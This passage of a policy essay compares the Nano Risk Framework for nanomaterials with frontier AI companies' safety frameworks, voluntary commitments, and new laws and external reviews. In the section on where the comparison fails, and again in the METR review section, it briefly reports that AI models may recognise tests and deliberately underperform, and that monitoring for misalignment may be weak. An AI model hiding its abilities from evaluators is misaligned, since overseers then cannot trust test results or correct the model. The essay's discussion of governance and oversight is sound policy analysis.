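Under the Framework, a review team inside the company decides whether a product goes ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

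Anthropic's arrangement is clearer about who is responsible, but in both designs the company judges its own product.

The two differ most in authorship. DuPont and Environmental Defense wrote a single procedure for anyone to use, whereas in AI an outside group supplied the idea and each company wrote its own version. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author's work with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the concept. METR's role was therefore similar to Environmental Defense's at the start, but METR did not co-author the companies' policies.

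AI companies write their own safety policies, which probably helped the idea spread, because a company will more readily accept rules it wrote itself. Twelve companies published such policies within about two years, whereas the Nano Risk Framework has only two documented users.

Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Its board must approve each change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes, but no outside group has to agree. Environmental Defense could at least have refused to put its name to a weaker version of the Nano Risk Framework.

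### How the AI frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Much of the shortfall was avoidable, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

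| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from each company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores predate the 2026 revisions. They also measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A low score is therefore better evidence of a vague policy than of dangerous conduct.

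The Nano Risk Framework, which the study does not cover, has several of the same weaknesses as the AI companies' policies. Every AI company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the Framework sets no acceptable level of risk. Most AI policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, as the Framework does for disclosure. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the Framework makes independent review optional. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the AI policies may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account. The same is true of the Framework, whose clearest effects were inside DuPont.

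The Framework handles unexpected risks better than most frontier AI safety frameworks. Most AI companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown dangers, because their policies concentrate on a few predefined threats. The Framework's base set is also a fixed list, but it is broad enough that companies must investigate properties nobody has flagged as a problem. DuPont's discovery of a fire hazard in its nano-sized iron shows why this is useful.

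### Where the comparison fails

Toxicologists had to adapt their established tests for nanomaterials, but they already knew how to run an inhalation study and what damaged lung tissue looked like. AI developers are still working out how to measure many of the abilities their policies cover. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a requirement for a fixed safety margin between its models and its thresholds because evaluation methods could not support confident predictions. It also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating those abilities was low.

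Unlike a nanomaterial, an AI model may also recognise a test and act differently or deliberately perform badly. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of testing among the limitations of its August risk assessment, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on awareness and deliberate underperformance. A reassuring test result is therefore a weaker reason to relax controls on a model than on a nanomaterial.

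The potential harms also differ. The Framework deals with harm to workers, consumers and the environment. Anthropic's policy concentrates on threats to human existence or the stability of global systems, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Industrial chemicals can also do global damage, but chlorofluorocarbons depleted the ozone layer slowly enough for governments to phase them out. The Framework's sixth step relies on having time to learn from new evidence and change course, but Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI harms could be irreversible, leaving little opportunity to learn from accidents.

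Nanomaterial safety is mostly about preventing accidental exposure, and the Framework leaves security outside its scope. AI developers also have to stop adversaries from stealing their models or tricking the models into helping with an attack.

One company's caution is less effective against the misuse of AI than against workplace exposure to nanomaterials. DuPont's respirators and enclosures protected its workers whatever its competitors did. If an AI developer refuses to help someone build a weapon, that person may turn to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

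## What the precedent shows about AI self-regulation

Writers on AI policy sometimes use nanotechnology as a precedent, but few, if any, discuss the Nano Risk Framework by name. They usually consider how governments, companies and scientists handled the field as a whole, and they disagree about whether it went well.

### Who has drawn lessons from nanotechnology

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke (2021) looked for past cases of private actors coordinating to reduce a technology's risks. Loke began with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and compared six in more detail. The two most successful were the effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering. Loke counts nanotechnology among the failures,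 because its risks were less salient than those in the successful cases. The discussion covers nanotechnology in one sentence and does not name the Framework.

Loke identified five factors that seem to make self-governance more likely: salient risks, a threat of government regulation, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals or large customers, and support from respected scientists. Loke warns that the ratings are subjective and that six cases are too few to separate the factors' effects. Still, frontier AI looks better placed than nanotechnology on most of these factors. Few companies can train the most capable models, prominent researchers have warned about the dangers, and legislators have begun to act. If Loke is right about the factors, the failure of self-governance in nanotechnology is only weak evidence that it will fail in AI.

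In an essay for The Conversation summarising their 2023 commentary in Nature Nanotechnology, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley call nanotechnology a success and credit the field's wide engagement with activists, social scientists and other outsiders. They contrast this with AI, where the White House prioritised consulting chief executives and Senate hearings relied mostly on technical experts. In the essay they praise "multistakeholder partnerships" but do not name the Framework. Maynard knew of it, since he was the risk scientist who traced ISO's technical report back to it.

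These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Loke asked whether private actors managed to govern themselves, while Maynard and Dudley asked whether the technology developed without a public backlash. Neither outcome shows that voluntary programmes kept anyone safe, since even a weak programme would have appeared to work if the risks were small. Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, conclude that people had exaggerated both the risks and the promise of nanotechnology, and they found no evidence of a new wave of lung disease among workers.

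Marchant and colleagues write that most early voluntary initiatives soon disappeared and that industry settled on a handful, including the Framework and a code of conduct from the chemical company BASF. However, they draw their lessons for quantum technology and treat AI as a separate case study. Their claim that industry settled on the Framework is also hard to reconcile with its having only two documented users. *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance*, an earlier blog post by Marchant, also gives the Framework as an example of a soft-law programme.

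Other comparisons are more general. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) compared four fields, and its abstract mentions nanotechnology but no particular programme. Microsoft published Dionne's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, on nanotechnology regulation and its application to AI, but the company's summary describes the science and its uses without mentioning the Framework. The research organisation RAND chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering as its historical analogies for AI, and left out nanotechnology.

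There is little sign that the Framework directly influenced AI policy. It is useful as a comparison, which has to be based on the record of the case.

### Drafts of law, substitutes for law, or neither

Some people, including supporters of the Nano Risk Framework, have seen voluntary frameworks as drafts of later law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that regulators find it hard to write good rules for a technology whose harms and safeguards are poorly understood, and that a bad rule can do lasting damage. He cites US environmental reviews, which can take more than four years and have delayed clean-energy projects. His example of a better route is aviation, where early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and federal regulators later built on them.

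Loke's cases include similar sequences. After Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health made the conference's recommendations a condition of research funding. A voluntary practice can also acquire legal force through negligence lawsuits, as Marchant expected for nanotechnology. But governments do not always strengthen what they adopt. The US health department's guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the standards manufacturers had already written.

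Others think voluntary frameworks substitute for law and delay it, as the open letter's signatories did in 2007. The case for this view is stronger in AI than in nanotechnology. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every developer would benefit if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. A company will want to drop a promise that makes it lose its lead. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

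Delay may also be more dangerous, since some AI harms could be irreversible. Wildeford contrasts these harms with the 1911 collapse of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law.

The best defense of voluntary frameworks is that the realistic alternative is often no rule at all. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that companies sometimes use soft law as "whitewashing", but argues that comprehensive regulation cannot keep up with the technology. That argument was easier to make in 2019, before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

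A third view is that voluntary rules work only when someone outside the company can punish it for ignoring them. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers of genetically modified food to submit safety data before they sell a new product, but does not require it. According to Marchant and colleagues, every company that has put such a food on the market has complied, probably because refusing would have made regulators and the public distrust it. The EPA also asked nanomaterial producers to submit safety data voluntarily, but most ignored the request, and they had much less to lose than a food company that skipped the FDA's review.

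Insurers can also apply pressure. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, describe them as early "quasi-regulators" of nanotechnology and expect them to play a similar role in AI. Munich Re was writing about nanotechnology's liability risks by 2002, and in 2010 Lexington Insurance introduced a policy for nanomaterial manufacturers. Lexington seems to have since withdrawn it, and Tournas and Bowman knew of no significant claims for harm to health. Insurers press companies about losses they expect to pay for, so they may do little about a danger that has not yet produced claims, or one so large that no insurer could cover it.

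The pressure does not have to come from a regulator. Loke notes that Szilard's campaign succeeded without any apparent threat of regulation, although the physicists were responding to a war. Of the three views, this one fits the nanotechnology record best because it explains both why so few companies volunteered and why those few did.

### Do companies keep their promises?

The best test so far concerns eight earlier voluntary commitments on AI that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. They were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

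In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

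The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made media | 92% average |
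| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% average |
| Protecting model weights | 17% average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reporting a model's capabilities | Met by all 16 companies |
| Sharing information with government | Met only by OpenAI and Anthropic |

Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All of them described what their models could do, which is also good marketing. The watermarking average is inflated because many companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically, but the eight that made such models still averaged 84%.

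The low scores also need careful interpretation, because Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. Nor do the scores show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House had asked for.

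Vague wording made some promises almost impossible to break. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would fulfil them and require companies to publish evidence that they have done so.

Nobody could have done a similar study of the Nano Risk Framework because it had no register of users. A promise can also fail because a company rewrites it. Wang and colleagues scored companies against a fixed text published by the White House, but a company can change its own safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

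### Do company frameworks become law?

In AI, they have begun to. Stelling and colleagues noted in December 2025 that new legislation was building company frameworks into its reporting requirements.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue over $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

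New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. Its main requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws could face federal intervention. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his administration's policy.

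Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

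The EU Code also gives more detail than the state laws about what a framework should contain. It calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared the company policies of September 2025 with this requirement and found a large gap. Anthropic and OpenAI defined their thresholds mostly in words and did not explain how they chose them. xAI used numerical thresholds, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, but did not tie them to particular threats or safeguards.

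SB 53 has a different weakness. It requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework contains. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to write a vaguer one. The maximum penalty is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Nanotechnology regulation differed from AI regulation most clearly in timing and content. California passed its AI law two years after the first AI company published a framework. The EPA's general reporting rule came nearly ten years after the Nano Risk Framework and did not include the framework's procedure. The EU regulated nanomaterials sooner than the United States. Marchant and colleagues report that it required labels and safety data for nanomaterials in cosmetics in 2009 and labels for those in food in 2011. European legislators wrote these requirements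 themselves and did not require companies to create and follow their own risk procedures.

This is good evidence that voluntary frameworks can become drafts of law, though it does not rule out that they also weakened the law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The law he signed a year later stayed much closer to what the leading companies were already doing. Supporters can argue that the companies had shown such rules were workable, while critics can answer that the companies had limited what the state would require, which is close to what the open letter's signatories feared.

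### Can an outside group hold a company to account?

Malloy (2011), in *Nanotechnology Regulation*, classed the Nano Risk Framework as an extended form of self-regulation, in which a third party outside government helps write the rules. Environmental Defense had the most influence before publication, when it could argue over the text and refuse to sign. Afterwards, it could not check whether a company had followed the framework's steps.

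METR, which originated the idea of frontier safety policies, is in almost the reverse position. It has no veto over what companies put in them. Its influence comes later, when it examines whether a company's claims about a particular set of models are justified. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

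METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If so, the reassurance could weaken as the models improve, even if nothing else changes.

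METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and came to believe from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review learned that the missing evidence was unfavourable, though they had to trust METR's judgement of how much it mattered. The Nano Risk Framework did not require an outside check of this kind.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well for simple systems but less well for frontier models that can recognise a test. A reviewer could see everything the company has and still reach the wrong conclusion. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six AI governance arrangements compared in the paper, but included them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

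An outside reviewer also depends on the company's staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

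The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company must be able to protect sensitive information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while working with a legitimate evaluator. But if staff believe they could be fired for speaking frankly to a reviewer, the reviewer will learn less, whatever the company intended. Environmental Defense faced a milder version of this problem when it worked inside DuPont's laboratories under a non-disclosure agreement, because there too the company controlled what the outsider could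 learn and repeat.

Law can reduce that dependence, but so far it has done so only partly. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but its list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR. The law also requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The EU Code goes further and generally calls for signatories to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.
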